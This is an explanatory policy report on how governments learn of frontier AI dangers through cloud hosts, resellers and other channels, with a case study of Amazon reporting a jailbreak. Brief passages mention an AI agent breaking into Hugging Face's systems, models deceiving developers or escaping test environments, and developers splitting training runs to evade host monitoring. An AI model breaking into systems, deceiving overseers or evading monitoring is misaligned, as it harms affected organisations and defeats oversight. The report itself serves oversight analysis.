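# How governments learn about the dangers of frontier AI models from sources other than the developers

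## What governments need to know and what developers tell them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading ones, and other American and Chinese companies are some way behind. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments take an interest in them because the same skills can cause serious harm. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers. A model with expert knowledge of biology could help someone make a biological weapon, and a model that works on its own can do things its developer never intended.

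A government that wants to know how dangerous a model is can ask the company that built it. Developer disclosure is what the company tells the government or the public, whether required or voluntary. Information can also arrive through a channel, which is a route that starts with someone other than the developer, such as a cloud company, an outside tester, a business customer or a concerned employee. Developer disclosure is the obvious place to start because the company has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them.

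The term "frontier" is hard to define in law. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner calls it a moving benchmark because today's best model will be ordinary next year. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold, and most have based it on the amount of computing used in training. California's law sets it at 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. The European Union sets it ten times lower, at 10²⁵, so a model can count as frontier there but not in California. EU officials can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The US federal government uses a classified test of hacking ability instead of training compute.

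### Four facts about a model

A government first needs to know what a model can do when a determined person pushes it, including whether it could run a cyberattack from start to finish or guide a novice through the hard parts of making a pathogen. Ordinary use rarely reveals this, because ordinary users do not ask for these things and the model usually refuses if they do.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block what slips through. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around these safeguards. To judge the safeguards, governments need to know how much skill and time a jailbreak takes, how much of the dangerous ability it unlocks, and how fast the developer can fix the weakness.

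Governments also need to know how models behave inside the company, because developers use their own models long before the public does. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that these internal models will usually be more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, especially during tests of dangerous abilities. They write that after a model got out of control, an official would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before.

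Finally, a government needs to know who has access to the model, including paying customers, early partners and staff, and who might steal its weights. The weights are the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and a thief who has them can run it without the developer's filters.

### What developers must or may disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get the power to check. The study treats the law mainly as a way of producing evidence for later policy, which seems the right way to judge it.

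California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in an unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from their internal use of models. This last duty is the most unusual, because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. Developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements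 about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares SB 53 with its European counterpart in a guide it updated on July 28, 2026. The EU's AI Act sets the basic duties, and a Code of Practice spells out how a developer can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Before a model goes on the EU market, signatories send the European AI Office a report on it, including why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They should also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release.

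| | SB 53 (California) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | US order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Those that volunteer |
| At release | Public report with summaries of risk assessments | Detailed report to the AI Office | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
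| After an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty |
| Compulsion | Fines up to $1 million per violation | AI Office enforcement due from August 2, 2026 | None in the text |

The two sets of incident rules differ in more than their deadlines. Under the Code, developers must report the theft of a model's weights within five days. Under SB 53, they must report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. The Code also requires developers to analyze the root cause and describe the chain of events. Developers reporting in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that take effect on January 1, 2027, and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. From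 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of whether companies followed their procedures, but not of whether their models are safe.

At the federal level, the executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, only tells agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that this must not be read as a licensing requirement. Coverage depends only on hacking ability, so the framework could miss a model that is poor at hacking but very good at helping people make bioweapons. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, so the framework might never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

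It is hard to find out how the framework works in practice. It was ready by its August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

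Conner also argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner is a critic of the administration, but these events lend the argument some support, since a developer that saw them would hesitate to decline an invitation.

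Of the four facts, these rules cover capabilities best. They cover safeguards mostly through the developer's summary of its own tests, and behavior inside the company through California's quarterly summaries. They require little information about access. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects its weights and what general restrictions it places on use, but not to say who its users are.

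### Why disclosure is not enough

Developers are sometimes unaware of a danger themselves. Their tests may miss an ability that a user later finds, and they cannot watch everything that happens on a customer's machines. SB 53 counts its 15-day reporting deadline from discovery, so a company that never notices an incident does not break the law by failing to report it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the federal threshold, because the criteria are classified. In the most famous case so far, the victim told the public first. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible.

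A developer that does know of a danger may have reason to play it down. Bad news can delay a launch, and since June it can also bring export controls. Arnold and Llerena note that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They also see a problem with requiring companies to share their risk assessments. If a company must hand over any assessment it makes, but the law sets no minimum for what it must assess, the easiest way to have nothing alarming to report is to look less carefully. SB 53's quarterly summaries are open to this objection, though a company's published framework limits how little it can assess, because the framework is legally binding and must cover internal use.

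It is harder to say whether companies have in fact played down dangers. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI's chief executive had openly described that model as the company's first to reach its "high" risk category for cybersecurity, so the company was hardly concealing the danger. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Companies can even have a motive to exaggerate dangers, because a frightening ability is also an impressive one. They do have an incentive to play dangers down, but that doesn't mean they always do so.

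The third gap is legal. A developer may know about a danger, have no wish to hide it, and still not be required to report it. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face break-in arguably met the first two of these conditions, but that the last was very hard to satisfy. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

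Snow's office has defended the result by saying the law was never supposed to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, since reports of every intrusion would overwhelm a small office. But Arnold and Llerena have the stronger argument, because the law requires a company to decide whether a model was deceptive, and whether catastrophe has become more likely, before it sends a report meant to help officials decide the same questions. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

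A report that reaches the state may not reach the federal government. SB 53 lets the office pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but the provision does not mention the summaries of internal use, which a national security official would probably most want to read.

### Five steps from danger to action

Channels can fill some of these gaps, but each can fail at several points. It helps to break every one of them into the same five steps:

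1. The source sees something.
2. It recognizes what it sees as dangerous.
3. It decides to report.
4. The government checks the report.
5. The government acts.

Suppose a company uses a model to maintain its servers, and one night the model copies a file of passwords to an outside machine. The company will notice only if it keeps logs and an engineer reads them, and the engineer may mistake the copying for a software bug. Even if the engineer identifies the cause correctly, the company's lawyers may prefer not to report it, because customers would learn that their data was exposed. An official who receives a report needs the skill to interpret it and, usually, access to the model. Someone must also have the legal power to act and be willing to use it.

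Chains like this lose more than people expect. Suppose a source sees 80% of the real dangers in its field of view, recognizes 70% of what it sees, and reports 70% of what it recognizes, so that it reports 39% of the dangers (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the government confirms 60% of those reports and acts on 60% of the ones it confirms, about 14% of the original dangers lead to action. These numbers are invented, but the losses multiply whatever the real rates are, so improving a step that already works well gains little.

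The steps also affect one another. A weak fourth step weakens the third, because a source that expects officials to ignore its report has less reason to send one.

### How much one report should change an estimate

Two numbers summarize how well a source performs over the first three steps. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that a channel reports. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it reports as dangerous. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which says how much a report should change one's estimate. The rule is short:

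odds after a report = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds here means the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models hide a serious danger, and that a channel reports 40% of these models and 4% of the rest. Of 1,000 models, 50 hide a danger, and the channel reports 20 of them. It also reports 38 of the other 950, so 20 of its 58 reports, or about 34%, are right. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 4 = 10, so a report raises the odds that a model hides a danger from 1:19 to 10:19.

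The likelihood ratio for an absence of reports is the share of dangerous models the channel misses (60%) divided by the share of harmless models it correctly leaves alone (96%), which is 0.625. An absence of reports therefore lowers the estimated probability of danger only from 5% to about 3%, whereas one report raises it roughly sevenfold. Unless the channel catches most dangerous models, an absence of reports is little evidence of safety.

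Changing the rates, and keeping the 5% starting point, shows which number does what:

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Estimate after a report | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 34% | 3% |
| 80% | 4% | 51% | 1% |
| 40% | 1% | 68% | 3% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 4% |

Reducing false alarms does most to make a report informative, while raising the hit rate does most to make the absence of a report informative. The probability of danger before any report also matters. If only 1% of models have a serious hidden danger, a report from the original channel raises the estimated probability that a model has one to just 9%.

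Real reports are more complicated than this. Danger comes in degrees, and a report that includes a working jailbreak deserves a far higher likelihood ratio than a vague complaint from the same source. For most AI channels, the rates are guesses. The arithmetic is still worth doing because, to do it, an official has to estimate how often the source would have sent the same report about a harmless model.

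Errors can also be either noise or bias. Noise goes in both directions, as when a tired tester overrates one model and underrates the next, and more observations tend to cancel it out. Bias goes in one direction, so collecting more reports with the same bias doesn't reduce it. Officials can correct for a bias they know about, using the same formula. Suppose a developer tends to play dangers down, admitting to 20% of real dangers and wrongly reporting danger in 1% of harmless cases. Its admission should raise the estimate from 5% to about 51%, while its reassurance lowers it only to 4%. Now suppose a rival company is quick to raise alarms, reporting 70% of the dangerous models and 35% of the harmless ones. Its alarm raises the estimate only to about 10%, but its silence lowers it to about 2%, further than the developer's own reassurance does.

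## What cloud hosts can see and report

Most AI developers rent at least some of the chips they use. Anthropic runs its models largely on Amazon's and Google's machines, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's as it grew. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud hosts, which rent developers the data-center computing to train and run models, or resell access to finished models. A host can notice, without the developer's cooperation, that someone is building a frontier model, because the work happens on the host's machines.

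### What a host can observe from outside

Hosts promise not to read their customers' code and data, but they can learn a lot without doing so. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out how much they can learn by studying hosts' privacy policies and interviewing six hosts. Hosts already record most of the useful information to bill customers and keep the machines running.

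| What the host can record | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses, login times | Who the customer is | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work is training, and roughly how much computing it takes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
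| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, more precisely | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | What the model is and what it learned from | Hosts don't normally look |

Identity is the easiest of these to fake, since a customer can give false details or rent through a shell company. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing a banking practice called enhanced due diligence, in which a bank investigates who ultimately owns a high-risk customer. Investigating every customer this way would be far too expensive, but very few rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

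To estimate how much computing a customer used, a host can start from the bill:

computing used = number of chips × top speed of one chip × time × utilization

Utilization, the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilization. A customer renting 20,000 of them for the same period would just reach that threshold at 100% utilization but only a third of it at 34%, which is still more than three times the European threshold. Billing records therefore give the host an upper limit on the number of operations, and it needs measurements of chip activity, memory traffic or power to narrow the estimate.

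Training looks different from inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. In training, tens of thousands of chips work in step for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centers load the power grid, compares training to a large industrial plant, with thousands of chips at or near full power for several days to months. Power use during inference rises and falls unpredictably as users' requests arrive.

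*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a classifier learned to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work by their electric current. An external probe sampled the current ten million times a second, recording 930 five-second traces from seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs. The classifier was 97% accurate, even on models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognize by the step in which the program updates the model's weights.

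AI training is harder to identify in real data centers than in the laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. This is compatible with the laboratory result if the warning is about ordinary power meters, which are far slower than a laboratory probe. Measurements from working data centers are also hard to get. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method for spotting training in a whole site's power use, but it uses data from a mathematical model because real measurements were lacking.

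Heim and colleagues point out that earlier classifiers reached about 95% accuracy mostly on jobs that the researchers had run themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error sends a false report to a regulator. The host can reduce the number of false reports by screening customers first. Suppose it runs 10,000 jobs on AI chips in a month, and five of them are frontier training runs. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag about 500 harmless jobs. If the host first excluded every customer without enough chips for a frontier run, leaving twenty, the classifier would wrongly flag about one. The host could then ask that customer what it was doing. Heim and colleagues propose a process that narrows the pool in this way. The host lists the few hardware setups capable of frontier training, asks customers who want them to declare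 what they will do, and checks the declarations against the measurements.

Cloud hosts find it harder to tell training from inference than they did in 2024. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Making the attempts is inference, so much of such a run looks like a model serving customers, except that little of the traffic leaves the data center. Customers also have more reason to hide large training runs now that governments watch for them.

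The simplest way for a developer to hide a training run from cloud hosts is to split the work. It can train for a month with one host and then move the partly trained model to another, or open several accounts that seem unrelated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that one actor may be behind many of a host's customers. It also rejects the popular method of looking for the high-precision arithmetic once typical of training, because some developers now train at low precision. Heim and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a customer uses computing as well as how much it uses in total, because a customer that trains in stages must still rent a huge cluster at each stage. But no host can see what another host's customers do, or what happens in a data center that a developer owns. Only a government that collected records from all the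 hosts and from these developers could work out how much computing went into the whole training run.

### What stays hidden

A host that rents out chips can't see what data a model was trained on or whether its developer ran a safety test. It also can't see what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, how it behaves inside the developer's company or who has access to it. The host's records show only that a model of a certain size probably exists and whose it is. Size is a rough guide to ability, but an official can't tell from it whether a particular model is good at making pathogens.

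Confidential computing might change this. Some modern chips can run code in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot see into, and can issue a signed statement about what ran there. A developer could use this to prove to its host, or directly to a regulator, that it ran a certain test and got a certain result, while keeping the model secret. According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully proven the technique in commercial use when they wrote. The developer would also still choose whether to prove anything, and could use the same sealed area to hide more from its host than it does now.

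Cloud hosts' records are more useful for explaining a known incident than for revealing an unknown danger. If a model escaped and attacked other companies, an investigator could use its host's records to find out which customer's machines the attack came from and when it started.

### Four roles for hosts

Heim and colleagues propose that hosts act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A securer protects models from theft. Large hosts already defend well against opportunistic thieves but probably not against a foreign intelligence service. A record keeper preserves information about customers and their computing, which hosts already do for business reasons. A verifier checks whether customers are telling the truth, for instance by comparing a declared training run with the power it used. An enforcer cuts off customers that break the rules. Hosts can easily close an account,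 but they can't easily block a single model because they don't know which model an account is running.

Reporting to the government is separate from all four in this scheme. By default, hosts would keep their records and hand them over only when the law required it, though regulators might demand automatic reports of very large training runs. This restraint is meant partly to protect privacy. Keeping good records without sending reports would help investigators but would not warn anyone.

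Governments already give private companies such jobs. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and American cloud companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find. These duties work because companies can recognize a false passport or an illegal image on sight. Cloud companies can't recognize a dangerous model that way.

### Hosts that resell access to models

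Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to models, including ones that other companies built. The customer sends a prompt, and the host runs the model and returns the answer. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, although they think the same four roles could help there.

A cloud company that resells access to models can see far more than one that only rents out chips, because it handles both the prompts and the answers. It can automatically scan them for questions about nerve agents, successful jailbreaks, or the mass querying a rival might use to copy a model. It may be the only company able to do so. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its service for reselling models, that it doesn't share their prompts with the models' developers, so a developer may never find out that a customer misused its model there.

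A reseller can also learn about a model by using it, without reading customers' messages. Its engineers test new models before the company offers them, and its security staff try to break them. Amazon, which warned the White House in June 2026, was a reseller of this kind.

Resellers can miss dangers too. Some customers negotiate terms under which the host doesn't store their prompts, and a patient attacker can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look innocent. Resellers also see a model only once its developer is ready to sell it, so they don't see models kept for internal use.

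### American rules for hosts

The US government first tried to enlist cloud hosts to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers to attack American targets. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make American hosts verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 extended the checks to foreign companies that resell American hosts' services and added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

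Commerce published its draft rule on January 29, 2024, as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). It would have required hosts to run a customer identification program, certify it every year and take responsibility for their foreign resellers' compliance. Hosts would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that Commerce asked for comments on every aspect of the draft, and much of it was therefore still undecided.

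Critics had already objected to the plan to check all foreign customers, whether or not they developed AI. Heim and colleagues cite a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which thought the plan would do little to stop hackers while raising privacy problems and driving customers to foreign hosts. Heim and colleagues themselves objected that the draft covered only foreigners, though a dangerous model could just as well come from an American company. Under the 2023 order, American developers reported their own large training runs, and nobody was in a position to check those reports. Heim and colleagues wanted hosts to check them.

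President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, since he had issued it himself, but the duty to report AI training lost its legal basis, and Commerce has not finalized its 2024 draft rule.

Federal law discourages hosts from volunteering information. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store or process data for the public to give the government a customer's messages or records without a legal order. It has exceptions, including one for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but a suspicious training run would rarely qualify. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let hosts report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), an announcement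 from Gottheimer's office, describes this reporting as voluntary, but it also quotes Moolenaar as saying the bill would "require" hosts to verify their users. Either way, the bill would cover only customers linked to foreign adversaries.

The restriction protects customers' records but does not cover how a model behaves. A host can test a model it resells and tell an official what the model did without disclosing any customer's information. American law therefore leaves hosts freer to report what they learn by testing models than what they learn by monitoring customers.

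The newest rule comes from export control, the system of licenses for selling sensitive technology abroad. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this practice on November 19. Anyone supplying advanced American chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centers already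 serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. They must also look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, Commerce's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which would need almost twenty years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed earlier. The threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting work among them.

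The rule covers far smaller customers than the 2023 order would have, but it produces narrower information. Officials will learn from license applications which Chinese companies rent chips, where, and how many, but not what those companies' models can do. The rule does not apply to American developers.

The European Union has no equivalent. Its AI Act puts the duties on developers. A separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud hosts to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, but this covers attacks and failures that affect the host's own service. China comes closer, because its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer models to the public, including through a programming interface, to report users who break the law. Chinese resellers therefore have a duty that American ones lack, although the measures mainly aim to control content.

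### Whose side a host is on

A host's main business interest is to avoid reporting its customers. Renting 60,000 chips for 90 days uses about 130 million chip-hours, which would bring in about $260 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A host that reports such a customer risks losing that income and scaring off other customers, who chose it partly because it keeps their information confidential.

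Many hosts also own stakes in the AI developers they serve. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI. If a host's report led officials to hold back a model, the host would lose money on its investment as well as on its cloud business. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining these partnerships in 2024, over concerns about competition rather than safety.

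However, Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models, so a report about a rival's model could help them sell theirs. A host may therefore be quicker to see danger in a competitor's model than in its own. When a developer trains on its own machines, as Google does, there is no outside host to observe the training.

One company can face these pressures at the same time. Amazon competes with Anthropic, owns shares in it, rents it chips and sells its models. An official who receives a warning from such a company should ask which of its interests the warning serves. A warning that costs the host money deserves more weight than one that helps its sales, because the host is less likely to send it without good grounds. A host that would lose money by speaking has a reason to stay quiet, so its silence is very weak evidence that a model is safe.

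### Banks as a precedent

Banks have done this sort of reporting for decades. When an American bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money from crime, it must generally file a suspicious activity report within 30 days with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The report includes a written account of what looked wrong, and FinCEN keeps it in a database that investigators can search. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from being sued over it. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, even if nothing looks suspicious.

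Financial institutions filed about 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, nearly 13,000 a day. It is hard to establish how many are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. They had reviewed some 16 million automatic alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, 4% of the reports led investigators to follow up with the bank. The true rate of use is probably higher, because banks would like fewer obligations and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2020 that more than 72% of staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the banking rules. Most reports could still go unread, since that figure measures how many investigators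 use the database.

### The crying-wolf model

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, offers an explanation of why so many reports might be of so little use. In the model, a bank watches transactions, can't be sure which are criminal, and decides which to report. The government investigates some of the reports. It fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting a harmless one. A report can't convey everything the bank knows, so investigators can't reliably tell strong suspicions from weak ones.

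A simplified version shows what happens when fines rise. The bank reports a transaction if the fine it expects for staying silent is greater than the cost of reporting:

chance of laundering × chance of being caught × fine > cost of a report

Suppose a report costs $500 and the authorities discover 10% of the cases that banks miss. The bank has 100 transactions that are 50% likely to be laundering, 1,000 that are 10% likely and 10,000 that are 1% likely, so on average 250 of the 11,100 are laundering. Investigators have time for 100 reports and pick them at random.

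| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if the chance exceeds | Reports | Real cases reported | Real cases investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 20% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $100,000 | 5% | 1,100 | 150 | 14 |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 11,100 | 250 | 2 |

Each increase makes the bank report more real cases, so it appears to do better, but its reports of harmless transactions grow much faster and investigators find fewer criminals. The likelihood ratio of a report falls from about 43 to 7 and then to 1, when the bank reports everything. Its reports then contain no information, and it no longer has a reason to watch its customers carefully.

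Takáts found the American record consistent with this. After 2001, fines for missed cases and the number of reports both rose, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. That is weak support, because the September 11 attacks changed law enforcement priorities in many other ways. The conclusion also depends heavily on investigators being unable to sort the reports. If each report came with an honest estimate of how suspicious the bank was, investigators could read the most suspicious ones first, and extra reports would do little harm. Takáts proposed smaller fines and a fee for every report a bank files, to discourage needless reports.

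### What carries over to cloud hosts

A duty for cloud hosts to report every training run above a set size is like the rule that banks report large cash transactions. It takes no judgment, so heavy fines for failing to report do not produce a flood of doubtful reports. A duty to report dangerous use of a model is like the duty to file suspicious activity reports. It requires judgment, so it has the full crying-wolf problem, in which heavy fines lead to so many doubtful reports that the important ones are hard to pick out.

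Customers could evade reporting by dividing a training run among hosts, just as criminals break large cash deposits into small ones to stay below the reporting limit, which banks call structuring. Banks can report customers freely because the law shields them, whereas American hosts face legal risk for doing so.

Heim and colleagues observe, however, that far fewer hosts could support frontier AI than there are banks. Perhaps a few dozen reports of large training runs would arrive in a year. Officials could read every one and call the host with questions, so needless reports would not bury the important ones.

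Hosts also know much less than banks about what to look for. Banks can study thousands of convicted money launderers, but there is no comparable collection of dangerous models, so a host has little to compare a suspicious customer with. The threat of fines is weaker too, because authorities can't punish a host for missing a case until they discover it, and without the host's report they have few ways of learning that a model is dangerous.

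A bank rarely depends on one depositor, but a host that has built data centers for a single AI developer may depend on it heavily, and would lose far more by reporting than a bank does. The bigger risk with hosts that rent out chips is therefore that they stay silent, and a government could reasonably fine them for failing to report a large training run.

The danger with resellers is more like the one with banks, that they will report too much. They handle enormous numbers of prompts, and their filters will flag many harmless ones, since a security student's question can look just like a hacker's. If a government fined resellers heavily for every misuse they failed to report, they would soon forward everything their filters caught. A better rule would require fewer, more detailed reports, with information such as the jailbreak, the model's answer and the reseller's estimate of how serious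 the misuse is.

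## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Amazon's warning to the White House about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a cloud host warning a government about a frontier model. The government acted three days after the discovery, and the people involved still disagree about much of what happened in between.

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not sell it to the public. Instead, a program called Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon was one of the first twelve partners. In June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to the trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with far stronger safeguards, went to everyone. Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers,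 smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company, who said that Anthropic had notified officials several times beforehand and that nobody objected. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch.

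Amazon's researchers began testing Fable after its release and within two days found a jailbreak that made it reveal information about software flaws. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials on another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy brought up the jailbreak and the officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day. The Financial Times put Jassy's talks with officials on Friday, but most accounts say Thursday. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

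At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., about a day after Jassy's call, and required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics about the danger. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

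Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give the government early access to future models and to tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks.

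### Had the government asked Amazon to test the model?

Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* that an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the government had asked the company for feedback on Fable. Amazon hinted at the same thing in a public statement, saying that governments often "seek our counsel" on security risks, but declined to discuss details. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe something closer to an accident. Both could be true if an official had asked for Amazon's views on Fable and Jassy happened to give them on a call about another subject. But every account of the request comes from people close to Amazon, who would rather the company seem to have answered a question than to have informed on a partner.

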